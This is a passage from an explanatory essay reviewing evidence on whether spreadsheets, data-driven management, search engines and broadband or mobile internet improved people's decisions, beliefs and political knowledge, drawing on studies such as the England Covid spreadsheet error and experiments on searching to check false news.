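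But sniff tests do miss large errors. One analyst discovered a mistake worth several million dollars by luck, on the night of the presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which left out a large part of the analysis, and the result had already passed many sniff tests. A large non-profit organisation used a faulty worksheet for several years, affecting contracts worth about $10 million. The interviews can't measure how many such errors went unnoticed. The researchers also chose interviewees they expected to be thoughtful and frank, and these people may not be typical.

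If managers' own judgment protects a decision from a bad spreadsheet, it also limits how much a good spreadsheet can improve that decision. For example, if an executive would have approved a factory whatever the spreadsheet predicted, neither its errors nor its accuracy would have affected the decision.

Caulkins and colleagues found little targeted effort to prevent mistakes. Although 73 per cent of those who answered said that someone other than the author reviewed their spreadsheets, only 13 per cent of respondents used test cases and 7 per cent used auditing software. Few organisations outside finance had a formal policy, and many people replied, in effect, that they had never thought about having one but that it sounded like a great idea. At least eight described cases where the most important spreadsheets were checked less than the rest, because they were confidential, urgent or the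 work of a senior executive who answered to nobody. One public manager's annual budget always contained errors when it first came out, and trade unions and other interested groups helped to correct it.

### England's missing cases

People cannot catch errors in data that passes between computers without anyone looking at it. In autumn 2020, England's public health agency used Excel files to send positive Covid tests to the national contact-tracing service, which asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. The files were in an old format that could hold only 65,536 rows, and records beyond that limit were lost. Fetzer and Graeber (2020) report in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* that 15,841 cases, or 15 to 20 per cent of the total, went missing between 25 September and 2 October, which delayed the tracing of about 48,000 contacts. Checking whether the published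 figures looked plausible would probably not have revealed the fault. They averaged 4,853 new cases a day in the week before staff discovered it, which did not look absurd. The average for the next full week after the correction was 11,814.

Fetzer and Graeber used the accident as a natural experiment. Some of England's 315 local districts lost many more cases than others, apparently by chance, and infections and then deaths rose faster in those districts. The researchers estimated that the failure led to between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths, but advised against taking these numbers at face value, because epidemics grow non-linearly and spread across district boundaries. The abstract of the version published in 2021, included in Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary*, estimates that proper tracing reduced later infections by 63 per cent and deaths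 by 66 per cent relative to the cases that tracers initially missed.

A later study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), used individual records instead of district data and found much less harm. It compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing typically finished six days after the test for the delayed cases and three days after it for the rest. The delay should have mattered most for the people whom the cases' contacts went on to meet, because contacts who did not know they had been exposed could infect others. Among those they met outside the household, 7.9 per cent caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9 per cent in the comparison group. But most reported contacts lived together, and within households the delayed group did no worse. Overall, the infection rates were 5.8 per cent in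 the delayed group and 5.7 per cent in the comparison group, and hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

The two results differ greatly. Among the contacts outside the household whom Findlater and colleagues could follow, the differences in infection rates amount to fewer than a hundred extra infections over two steps of transmission. Unreported contacts and later spread would have to multiply that number more than a thousandfold to reach Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate. Findlater and colleagues point out that infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others, which could have distorted the district comparison. Fetzer and Graeber tested for such differences, and Johns Hopkins' *Does contact tracing work*, an appraisal of their study, notes that they looked carefully but could not rule out causes they had not measured. The individual records are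 also limited, because tracers completed their work with only about half of the contacts and deaths were too rare for a small difference to show. Still, the records cover the people whom the error actually affected, and they make a toll of 1,500 deaths hard to believe.

Contact tracing may have been having little effect at the time. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of the country's Covid measures, rates the evidence on it as inconclusive. If tracing was having little effect, the loss of records in England's spreadsheet did less harm than it would have done in a system that worked well. A simple comparison of the number of records sent with the number received would have exposed the fault on the first day.

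### Forty years of electric motors

Experiments and audits examine particular decisions, but if computers had greatly improved how organisations were run, the benefits should also have appeared in productivity, which is output relative to the labour and other resources used. For a long time they did not. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

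Paul David, an economic historian, offered an explanation in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

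**Complementary investment** is the training, reorganisation and new routines that an organisation needs before it can benefit from a new technology. If a chain of bakeries installs tills that record hourly sales, its decisions about what to bake will not improve until somebody learns to read the figures and each shop is allowed to change the next morning's order. The investment can make productivity look worse at first. If 10 of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its routines, it may sell 10 per cent less that year, and its accounts will show the lost sales but not the value of the new routines.

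American productivity growth did pick up for about a decade from the mid-1990s. This supports David's explanation but is weak evidence of better judgment, because productivity also rises when a firm sends out the same invoices with fewer clerks. *Strength in Numbers* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, 2011) gives more direct evidence. It surveyed 179 large public companies and found that those which based decisions on data had output and productivity 5 to 6 per cent higher. However, well-run companies may be more likely to consult data, and a single comparison cannot show whether using data made the companies more productive.

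Better evidence comes from surveys of factories by the US Census Bureau. *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2016) counts a plant as having adopted the practice only if it rated itself in the top two of five categories for both the availability and the use of data, tracked at least ten performance indicators, and set both short-term and long-term targets. The proportion of plants that met this standard rose from 11 per cent in 2005 to 30 per cent in 2010. Plants were more likely to adopt the practice if they were large, belonged to a firm with several sites, had more educated workers, or had managers who learned about new practices from more sources. A companion paper, *Data in Action*, compares the same plants over time. Plants that adopted the practice in those years produced 3 per cent more value than plants that did not, after allowing for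 their other inputs, and the improvement came after adoption, not before.

Under the definitions used here, much of this gain came from targeted effort rather than by default, because a plant that chooses indicators, sets targets and expects managers to consult them does so largely to make its decisions more accurate. The benefit was also distinct from that of owning more computers. But nobody outside the firms had to fund or organise the work. Cheap computing made it worthwhile, and managers did it because they expected it to raise profits. An optimist can fairly reply that markets are supposed to work this way, at least when the organisation that decides better also keeps the proceeds. The overall gain was also modest. If every plant that adopted the practice in those five years became 3 per cent more productive, average productivity across all plants would have risen by only about 0.6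 per cent.

The benefits of software that makes forecasts directly also depend on other investments. In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) studied the use of predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast demand and the like, in more than 30,000 American factories. More than 70 per cent already used such models in 2010, though mostly only once a year or once a month. Users were on average 1 to 3 per cent more productive, which was worth roughly $464,000 to $918,000 a year in extra sales.

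To test whether the models caused the difference, the researchers looked at plants that had to collect some of their data because of government rules. Such plants have more reason to try forecasting, even if their managers are no better than those elsewhere. Both the results and the timing suggested a causal effect, since productivity rose only after plants adopted the models. Regulation might affect productivity in other ways, so neither test is conclusive.

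Nearly all the gains went to plants that also had at least one of the following: a large stock of computer equipment, a substantial share of educated workers, or a production line designed for a steady, efficient flow. Plants with none of these gained almost nothing from the forecasting models they bought or built. Managers can train staff and buy equipment, but the study found that these adjustments were slow even over five years. Changing the production line is harder still because it can mean rebuilding the factory. Fewer than 1 per cent of plants a year switched to a continuous flow.

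## Did search engines help people judge what is true?

Unlike a spreadsheet, which works with figures its user types in, a search engine looks for material that other people have published. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes how the company's software chooses from hundreds of billions of pages. The software first estimates what a query means, so a search for "change laptop brightness" also finds pages about adjusting screen brightness. It then picks out pages that seem relevant, most simply because they contain the same words as the query, and ranks them by signs of quality, such as links from other prominent websites. The searcher's location and the age of the page can also affect the order.

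None of these signals directly measures whether a page is true. Links and matching words are a good guide to reliability when many knowledgeable people have written about a subject and linked to one another's work. When they haven't, the software can only rank the pages that exist, whether or not they are reliable.

### Nothing good to find

A **data void** is a search term for which there is little or no relevant material, or only bad material. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the harmless example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texan community of about 500 people. The first page of results was mostly entries that weather and property websites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and knew some basic tricks could probably have got them onto that first page. Few people look past it, and less than 3 per cent of queries on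 Microsoft's Bing lead to a click on the second page.

A void becomes dangerous when many people suddenly search for the same thing. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, because they knew there were few reliable pages about either. They influenced the first page of results and the suggestions in the search box. *Newsweek* then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut off the attribution and showed only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…".

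Most searches don't end this way. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. Their software classed between 0.44 and 1.16 per cent of the results pages as low-quality data voids. But someone checking a false story is much more likely than average to land in one.

### Checking the news

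Social media companies, charities and government agencies advise people to check a suspicious story by searching for it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice in the United States between 2019 and 2021. The researchers chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and, in most of the experiments, showed them to participants within two or three days of publication. Fact-checking organisations would rarely have covered a story by then, so the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers and took their most common verdict as the right answer. Participants could rate an article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

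In the first experiment, the researchers asked a random subset of participants to look for evidence online before rating an article. They rated false articles as true 5.7 percentage points more often than the others, a relative increase of 19 per cent. In the next three experiments, each person rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. In the fifth, the researchers again assigned people to groups at random, required people to use Google, and recorded their search results through a browser extension.

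The table gives the change in the percentage of ratings that were "true", in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles from low-quality sites | True articles from mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random groups | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +11.5 | about 0 |
| 4. As 2, articles on Covid | +6.7 | +8.5 | about 0 |
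| 5. Random groups, Google only | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

Searching made people more likely to believe most of the articles they had read, whether true or false. They still learned something, because in every experiment belief rose more for true articles from low-quality sites than for false articles, although some of these differences could be due to chance. Belief in true articles from mainstream sites had less room to rise, since 65 to 80 per cent of people already believed them without searching.

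Whether searching helps a reader therefore depends on which articles they check. If a reader checks 100 articles, 90 of them true, the results of the first experiment, where belief in true articles of all kinds rose by 7.2 points, imply that they would accept about 6.5 more true articles and 0.6 more false ones. If half of the articles are false, the results of the second experiment, where belief in true articles rose by only 2.1 points, imply that they would accept one more true article and three to four more false ones. People presumably check the stories they already doubt, so the second calculation may be closer to ordinary life.

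In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of people who had correctly rated a false article as false switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had believed a false article switched to "false".

In the second, third and fourth experiments, nobody rated an article twice without searching in between, so some of the change might have come from reconsidering the article rather than from searching. The fifth had a comparison group, but 62 per cent of the search group dropped out, against 20 per cent of the comparison group, probably because the search group's browser extension was more awkward to use. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often. Still, belief in false articles rose in all five experiments, and the first had neither the missing comparison nor the uneven dropout.

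The same team reports in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* that encouraging people to search increased belief in both true and false news, whereas giving them the full article or its source made them better at telling the two apart. Other researchers got a more encouraging result in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 people watched misleading videos and their average credibility ratings for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after an internet search. The group was small, but the fall was too large to put down to chance.

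### "Engineered famine"

The recordings from the fifth experiment suggest why searching did harm. When people searched about a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent when they searched about a true one. The reliability ratings came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100.

Queries that copied the article's wording were more likely to return unreliable links. About 9 per cent of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these produced at least one unreliable link, compared with 21 per cent of other queries. The gap arose partly because the search found the original article again, but it remained wide (57 per cent against 18) when Aslett and colleagues excluded that article. One false story claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates had put the United States at risk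 of an "engineered famine". Reliable outlets write about famines but have little reason to use that phrase. Among searches that included "famine", 63 per cent of those that also included "engineered" produced an unreliable link, and none of the others did.

Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable links, with no detectable rise among people who saw only very reliable ones. The links may not have caused this difference, because people chose their own search terms, and those who pasted in the headline tended to have weaker digital skills, which might have made them easier to fool anyway. Even people who saw only reliable links were no better at rejecting false stories than people who had not searched. Most false stories never receive a fact-check, so a careful reader may find ten sound articles about food supplies but none that mentions the claim.

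Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed 765 of the recorded queries about false articles. People who ended up recognising an article as false had typed more queries than those who believed it (an average of 1.8 against 1.5) and had borrowed fewer words from the headline. The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave most of them one of four tips, such as to use their own words or to read all the results before writing a query. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the results people found. The proportion who spotted the false article ranged from 51 to 78 per cent across the tips and was 60 per cent without one, but the groups, of about 40 people each, were too small for these differences to mean much. A one-sentence tip also provides much less instruction than a course in checking sources.

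### Feeling well informed

Searching may affect people's confidence as well as their beliefs. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found across nine experiments that people who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, afterwards thought they could give better answers to questions on unrelated subjects. The effect persisted when the comparison group spent as long on the task and read the same material, and it appeared even when the search had turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

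This finding has held up fairly well. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four further experiments that replicated it. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain things higher than people who only read the same explanations. Lew and Flanagin (2024) cite other work in which people who had searched the web also rated their memory and intelligence more highly. All of these are self-ratings. Someone who overrates their understanding might stop reading too soon or argue with a doctor who knows better, but the experiments didn't test for that.

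A better-known claim about search engines has weaker evidence behind it. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people are less likely to remember details they expect to be able to find online. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* illustrates their interpretation with a husband who relies on his wife to remember a friend's birthday. In one of the 2011 experiments, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colour of various words. They were slower when the words related to computers, apparently because the questions had made them think of going online, so those words distracted them.

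In 2018, a project that repeated 21 prominent social science experiments tried the colour-naming test again and failed to reproduce the result, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The difference was in the same direction as before, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 45 per cent of the time. Sparrow and colleagues had not supplied their materials, so the team could not be sure its test matched the original exactly. Two later attempts also found no clear evidence of the effect, as their titles indicate: *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* and Shaw's *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty* (2022).

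These replications tested the distraction effect, so the claim about memory might still be right. If it is, its effect on judgment is unclear. Forgetting the boiling point of lead doesn't harm someone who can look it up in seconds. But people also use what they remember to notice when something is odd, and a reader who knows nothing about famines is less likely to question the word "engineered".

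### Looking up symptoms

Search engines have a better record with medical questions, though not a strong one. For *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave each of 5,000 American adults a short description of a health problem and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. Participants named up to three likely causes and decided how soon the relative needed care, a decision doctors call triage. They then searched the internet, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

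The proportion who named the right cause rose from 49.8 to 54.0 per cent. The proportion who correctly judged whether the relative needed care within a day did not really change, going from 74.5 to 74.1 per cent. For comparison, 21 primary care doctors working without the internet got 96 per cent of the diagnoses and 91 per cent of the triage decisions right.

Most people kept their first answer. Only 15 per cent changed their diagnosis from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and for every nine who corrected a mistake, about five abandoned a correct answer. With triage, the changes for better and for worse cancelled out, so people's knowledge improved slightly but their decisions did not, even though a diagnosis helps a family mainly by guiding what they do next. Participants' average confidence stayed at 3.8 on a five-point scale. That seems to conflict with the experiments on zips,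 but here people were rating particular answers about a sick relative, and a page of alarming possibilities may have made them hesitate.

A smaller study of minor ailments found a much larger gain. *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* reports that 155 people guessed a diagnosis and then searched, and that the proportion who were right rose from 11 to 44 per cent. Only four people gave up a correct first guess. Another 34 people thought they recognised the condition and didn't search, and just nine of them were right. The low starting point left much more room for improvement than in Levine and Mehrotra's study. Later experiments have compared search engines with chatbots on similar medical cases.

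### Old questions and new ones

Search may help with settled questions, about which experts have written good pages, and fail with new or contested ones. Several of the results fit this pattern. People gained when they looked up symptoms and did worse when they looked up recent false stories. In the news experiments, the harm appeared to be smallest for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false. Elsweiler and colleagues also had a language model write queries about the same 17 false articles more than two years later, and the news sites in the first set of results had an average reliability of about 95 out of 100. In the original recordings, the average was 87 for people who recognised the article as false and 83 for people who believed it. But the later searches used Bing instead of Google, and a machine's queries may be better than a person's, so the passage of time may not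 explain the whole improvement.

One result from the third news experiment doesn't fit, because people who searched three to five months after publication still became more likely to believe false articles, by almost as much as people who had searched in the first two days. The passage of time doesn't guarantee good pages on a question, since somebody has to write them, and correcting a false claim about an obscure subject may never seem worth the effort.

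How people arrive at a question may matter as much as how old the question is. About two-thirds of the people with minor ailments to diagnose started from the symptoms, and fewer than a quarter started by testing a guess. Those who started from the symptoms described what they could see in their own words, or at least in words that nobody had chosen to mislead them. A reader who checks a news story starts with someone else's claim and often someone else's wording. If this explanation is right, a patient who searched for a miracle cure by name would do badly even if medicine had settled the question long ago. None of these researchers randomly assigned people to settled and unsettled questions, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

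The experiments probably understate the everyday value of search. Hardly anyone would test whether it helps people find a train time or the side effects of a common drug, where the answer is a single fact on a page whose owner has good reason to keep it accurate. The experiments also measure the effect of a few minutes' searching on people who have had search engines for years, so they provide little evidence of what those people would believe if search engines had never existed.

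Even in medicine, the gains came partly from deliberate effort. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that search engines may do little harm there because several of them display health information that major medical centres have prepared or checked. More generally, Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works* reports that the company made 4,500 improvements to its search engine in 2020 and tests changes with thousands of trained raters. Much of this work is at least partly aimed at improving people's judgment.

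Work of this kind can also stop without an announcement. For a time, Google placed a warning above results when its systems had little confidence in their overall quality. Robertson and colleagues saw this warning on 301 of their 1.4 million queries in October 2023 and on fewer in March 2024. By September 2024 the warning had disappeared, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. Many of the queries that used to trigger it, including one about mythical parasitic lizards, still led to the same sorts of sites.

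## Did the web make voters better informed and governments better run?

Most voters have less reason to look up politics than patients have to look up their symptoms, because one vote almost never decides an election. The web may therefore have changed most people's political knowledge very little. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know* (2007) offers a rough check. In February 2007 Pew interviewed 1,502 American adults about politics and current affairs. Nine of the questions matched, exactly or roughly, ones that pollsters had asked between 1989 and 1994, before most Americans had heard of the web. By 2007, 37 per cent of the public regularly got news from at least one kind of website.

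The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

| Question | 1989 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the vice-president | 74 | 69 | −5 |
| Name the governor of their state | 74 | 66 | −8 |
| Name the president of Russia | 47 (in 1994) | 36 | −11 |
| Does the US have a trade deficit? | 81 | 68 | −13 |
| Which party controls the House of Representatives? | 68 | 76 | +8 |
| Is the Chief Justice a conservative? | 30 | 37 | +7 |
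| Identify Tom Foley / Nancy Pelosi, leading House Democrats | 14 | 49 | +35 |
| Identify Dick Cheney / Robert Gates, defence secretaries | 13 | 21 | +8 |
| Identify John Poindexter / Scooter Libby, former White House aides on trial | 60 (in 1990) | 29 | −31 |

Several of these changes probably reflect what was in the news at the time. Poindexter's trial was part of the Iran-Contra affair, which lasted longer and got far more coverage than the scandal involving Libby. Trade with Japan was a bigger political issue in the late 1980s, and the Democrats had only just won back Congress when Pew asked who controlled the House. Across all the questions, Pew concluded that public knowledge had changed little.

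### More graduates, no more knowledge

Little change in knowledge is disappointing because Americans had much more education by 2007, and education was the best predictor of knowledge in the survey. People with postgraduate degrees answered about 17 of 23 questions correctly, while people who had not finished high school answered about eight. Pew therefore compared people with similar schooling on the five questions it had repeated exactly.

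| Education | Share of the public, 1989 | Share of the public, 2007 | At least four of five right, 1989 | At least four of five right, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 60% | 50% | 41% | 30% |
| Some college | 23% | 23% | 59% | 51% |
| College graduate | 17% | 27% | 80% | 74% |

Pew gives the shares for the top and bottom groups, and the middle group's share is inferred as the remainder. Weighting each group by its size gives the proportion of the whole public with at least four correct answers:

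1989: 0.60 × 41 + 0.23 × 59 + 0.17 × 80 ≈ 52 per cent

2007: 0.50 × 30 + 0.23 × 51 + 0.27 × 74 ≈ 47 per cent

If each group had kept its 1989 success rate, the 2007 figure would have been

0.50 × 41 + 0.23 × 59 + 0.27 × 80 ≈ 56 per cent.

So the public scored about nine points lower than its extra schooling would predict. Pew says the growing number of graduates kept overall scores from declining, but its own totals fell from 51 to 47 per cent, although that drop could just about be sampling error.

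The nine-point shortfall is based on the assumption that college makes people better informed, but some of the difference between the groups may exist before anyone enrols. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a quiz, and only the top two went to college. The college group averages 4.5 and the others 2. If the person who scored 3 had also gone to college and learned nothing about politics there, the averages would have been 4 and 1.5. Both averages would have been lower, even though nobody knew any less. If college only sorted people in this way, its growth would not have raised the public's score, and the shortfall would be the four or five points by which the total fell. The true shortfall is probably somewhere between that and nine points.

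A trend alone can't isolate the web's effect, and these figures stop in 2007, before most people had smartphones. But they rule out a large general rise in this sort of knowledge during the web's first decade or so.

Some people can gain even when the average doesn't change. In 2007, Pew found that 54 per cent of regular readers of the major newspapers' websites scored in roughly the top third of the public. These readers were unusually well educated and used many other sources too, but they still scored above average after Pew allowed for that. For the average to stay flat, other people must have learned less.

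### Nothing else on

Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, explains how both could happen at once. In the 1960s and 1970s the American television networks broadcast their news at dinner time. Many people turned on the television first and then chose whatever they disliked least. Little besides news was on at that hour, so they learned some politics by accident. Cable television and the web gave people who liked news as much of it as they wanted, and let everyone else avoid it.

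To test this, Prior asked 2,358 Americans in 2002 to rank ten kinds of television programme, and interviewed 1,650 of them again a year later. Only 5 per cent liked news best, while half neither disliked it nor put it among their top four. Liking news made little difference to what people knew about politics if they had neither cable nor home internet access. Among people with both, those who liked news best scored about 27 per cent higher on political knowledge than those who disliked it, after Prior allowed for their scores the year before. The gap between the most and least educated was about 9 per cent.

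Prior's estimates also imply that having both cable and the internet added about 1.1 points to the scores of people who liked news best and subtracted about 0.7 from the scores of those indifferent to it. The average effect across the sample is a loss of about 0.3 points, on predicted scores that ranged from roughly 7.5 to 10.5. This fits Pew's finding that the average hardly changed.

The estimated size of the gap is less convincing. A gap that widened by that much every year would soon be implausibly large, so the estimate probably includes older differences that the first interview measured imperfectly. Prior also checked the theory against national election surveys from 1996 and 2000, which had only crude measures of people's tastes. Cable widened the knowledge gap in both years, but the internet did not. The case against the early web is therefore weaker than the case against cable,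 though Prior expected faster connections to strengthen the web's effect.

The same choices affected who voted. Among people who ranked news in their top three, having cable and the internet raised the chance of voting from about 65 to 82 per cent. Among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance fell from about 69 to 64 per cent. In a population of only these two groups, in the proportions Prior found, news fans' share of voters would rise from 35 to 42 per cent. So the average voter could become better informed even if the average citizen did not. But people who stopped voting would have less influence over what governments did.

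### Four kilometres of copper wire

People who pay for an internet connection may differ from their neighbours in ways that a survey misses. Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, avoided this problem by using the layout of the German telephone network. Nearly all German broadband at the time was DSL, which sends data down ordinary telephone wires, and the signal was usually too weak more than about 4.2 kilometres from the exchange. Engineers had laid out the network for voice calls, so whether a village fell just inside or just outside the limit was largely a matter of luck.

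Falck and colleagues compared the change in turnout between the elections of 1995–99 and those of 2004–08 in 3,333 West German municipalities. Moving from no DSL to full availability reduced turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. A second comparison covered 1,800 municipalities that were too far from their exchange for DSL, though engineers could reconnect some of them to a nearer one. The estimated reduction was similar, at 3.4 points. In the first group, DSL's actual spread, 0.77 of full availability, would account for 2.8 points of a total decline of 7.5. In the early 1990s, before DSL existed, turnout had changed no differently in the places that were too far from a usable exchange, which supports the assumption that chance determined which places those were.

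The researchers found signs that broadband led people to watch less television, the main source of national political news, and to spend more time on entertainment. Newspaper sales did not fall. Turnout fell in national and state elections, but there was no clear effect in local ones, for which people depend more on newspapers. These results resemble Prior's account. In East Germany, the researchers compared areas with and without a type of fibre cable that was incompatible with DSL. They found no effect on turnout, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the West.

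In Italy, the loss of voters was temporary. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) found that broadband at first reduced turnout for parliamentary elections in Italian municipalities. Falck and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at about 8 per cent. The decline essentially reversed after 2008, as politicians learned to use the web and local grassroots groups came together in the Five Star Movement, a new party that attracted disenchanted voters.

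### Wet weather and council budgets

A fall in turnout matters more if governments respond to it. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, looked for such a response in England, where 6 per cent of households had broadband in 2003 and about three-quarters had it by 2011. They matched the number of subscribers to results from 7,707 electoral wards between 2006 and 2010. They used rainfall to separate the effect of broadband from the effects of differences between places with high and low demand for it. Rain damages telephone lines and makes broadband more expensive to provide, so it slowed its spread for reasons unrelated to local politics.

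Each extra percentage point of households with broadband reduced turnout in council elections by about 0.21 points. The decline was greatest in wards with more young and less-educated people. Rainfall had no clear effect on turnout between 1996 and 2000, before broadband arrived, so wet weather alone was probably not keeping voters at home.

The estimate is hard to believe when applied to large increases in broadband. A rise of 68 points would imply a fall of about 14 points in turnout, in elections where most people already don't vote. The differences in rainfall correspond to differences of only about one point in broadband, so there is no strong reason to extrapolate that far. The direction of the effect does match the German study.

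In England, unlike Germany, local newspapers seem to have lost readers to the web. Total sales of regional weeklies fell by about 65 per cent in a decade. The researchers estimate that broadband sped up the decline, although rainfall was a rather weak predictor of broadband in that part of the analysis. Broadband also seems to have helped sitting councillors keep their seats, as one might expect if fewer people were reading about the council's work.

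Gavazza and colleagues then compared the budgets of 113 councils. When broadband rose by one percentage point, spending per person on education, housing and social services was about 0.26 per cent lower, and local taxes were about 0.29 per cent lower. Spending on housing and social services, which poorer residents use most, appeared to fall further than spending on education, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers could not use rainfall here, because floods and storms might affect council spending directly, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

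Some councils with smaller budgets may simply have cut waste. But if a council spends less on housing because fewer of its tenants vote, it hasn't become any better at judging what the tenants need. Gavazza and colleagues also cite research from India, where governments responded faster to disasters in areas with higher newspaper circulation. If readers keep officials alert in this way, a town that loses its newspaper may lose scrutiny that faster internet doesn't replace.

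### What people learned from their phones

The most favourable evidence for the web comes from the spread of mobile internet. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of 3G coverage. 3G was the first generation of mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on a phone. It reached some regions of a country years before others, so the researchers could compare how opinions changed in each. As a check, they also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows network construction.

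In an average region, 3G reached an additional 39 per cent of the population during the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent. Older mobile networks, which could carry little more than calls and texts, had no such effect.

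Several results suggest that people lost confidence partly because they learned something true, and not merely because the internet made them gloomy or angry. 3G reduced confidence only where the government did not censor the internet, and it had more effect where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, it raised confidence. When real corruption came to light, including through the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, people's opinion of their government's honesty fell further in regions with 3G than in regions without it. Public beliefs about corruption therefore followed the facts more closely where people had mobile internet.

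This gain was partly unintended. The phone companies wanted customers and had no interest in exposing ministers. But the gain would have been smaller without the deliberate work of whoever leaked the Panama Papers and the journalists who made sense of them. 3G helped mainly by carrying the results to people who would not otherwise have heard about them.

The average fall in confidence is harder to interpret. People who judge evidence sensibly cannot expect new information to lower their opinion on average, because if they did, they would already have lowered it. Either people had trusted their governments too much before they had 3G, or they saw more bad news than good on their phones and didn't allow for it. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test how much of the effect came from false stories.

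Election results give some reason to suspect that both happened. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. In an average region, the decade's growth in 3G coverage reduced governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to any opposition party with a cleaner record. Guriev and colleagues accept that better information cannot fully explain the pattern, and they leave the reason open. Social media feeds may be part of it.

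The study measured what people believed and how they voted, not how ministers behaved afterwards. Its results therefore also don't establish that governments became more honest, although a minister who expects voters to hear about a bribe has more reason to refuse it.

### Putin, Yeltsin or Gorbachev

Much of the case that the web failed voters rests on quizzes, and a quiz may be a poor test of how well someone votes. Even small changes in the questions affect the scores. When Pew asked people to name the president of Russia, 36 per cent said Vladimir Putin. In a separate survey a month later, Pew offered a choice of Putin, Boris Yeltsin, Mikhail Gorbachev or someone else, and 60 per cent chose Putin. Only 7 per cent chose each of the wrong names, so lucky guesses probably account for about seven of the 60 points. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from people who recognise a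 name they can't recall. Since a ballot paper lists the candidates, recognition is closer than recall to what a voter needs.

This doesn't explain why scores didn't rise, because Pew used the harder kind of question in both years. The web may have changed what the question measures, though, since people have less reason to remember a governor's name when they can look it up. But looking things up helps voters only if they do it before they vote, and Prior's research suggests that many people use the web to avoid politics.

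A short quiz at least measures general attention to public affairs fairly well. About nine in ten people who could name Putin could also identify Barack Obama, then a senator. Fewer than 3 per cent of those interviewed knew a lot about domestic affairs but little about foreign affairs, or the reverse.

Someone who pays little attention may still vote well by relying on cues, such as the advice of a party or trade union whose interests they share. Suppose a town holds a referendum on rent control, and a tenant knows only that the local tenants' association supports it. If the association's advice would serve the tenant's interests nine times out of ten, a tenant who follows it can choose well that often, even if they would score zero on a quiz about housing policy. Someone who spent an evening reading about the issue might do no better.

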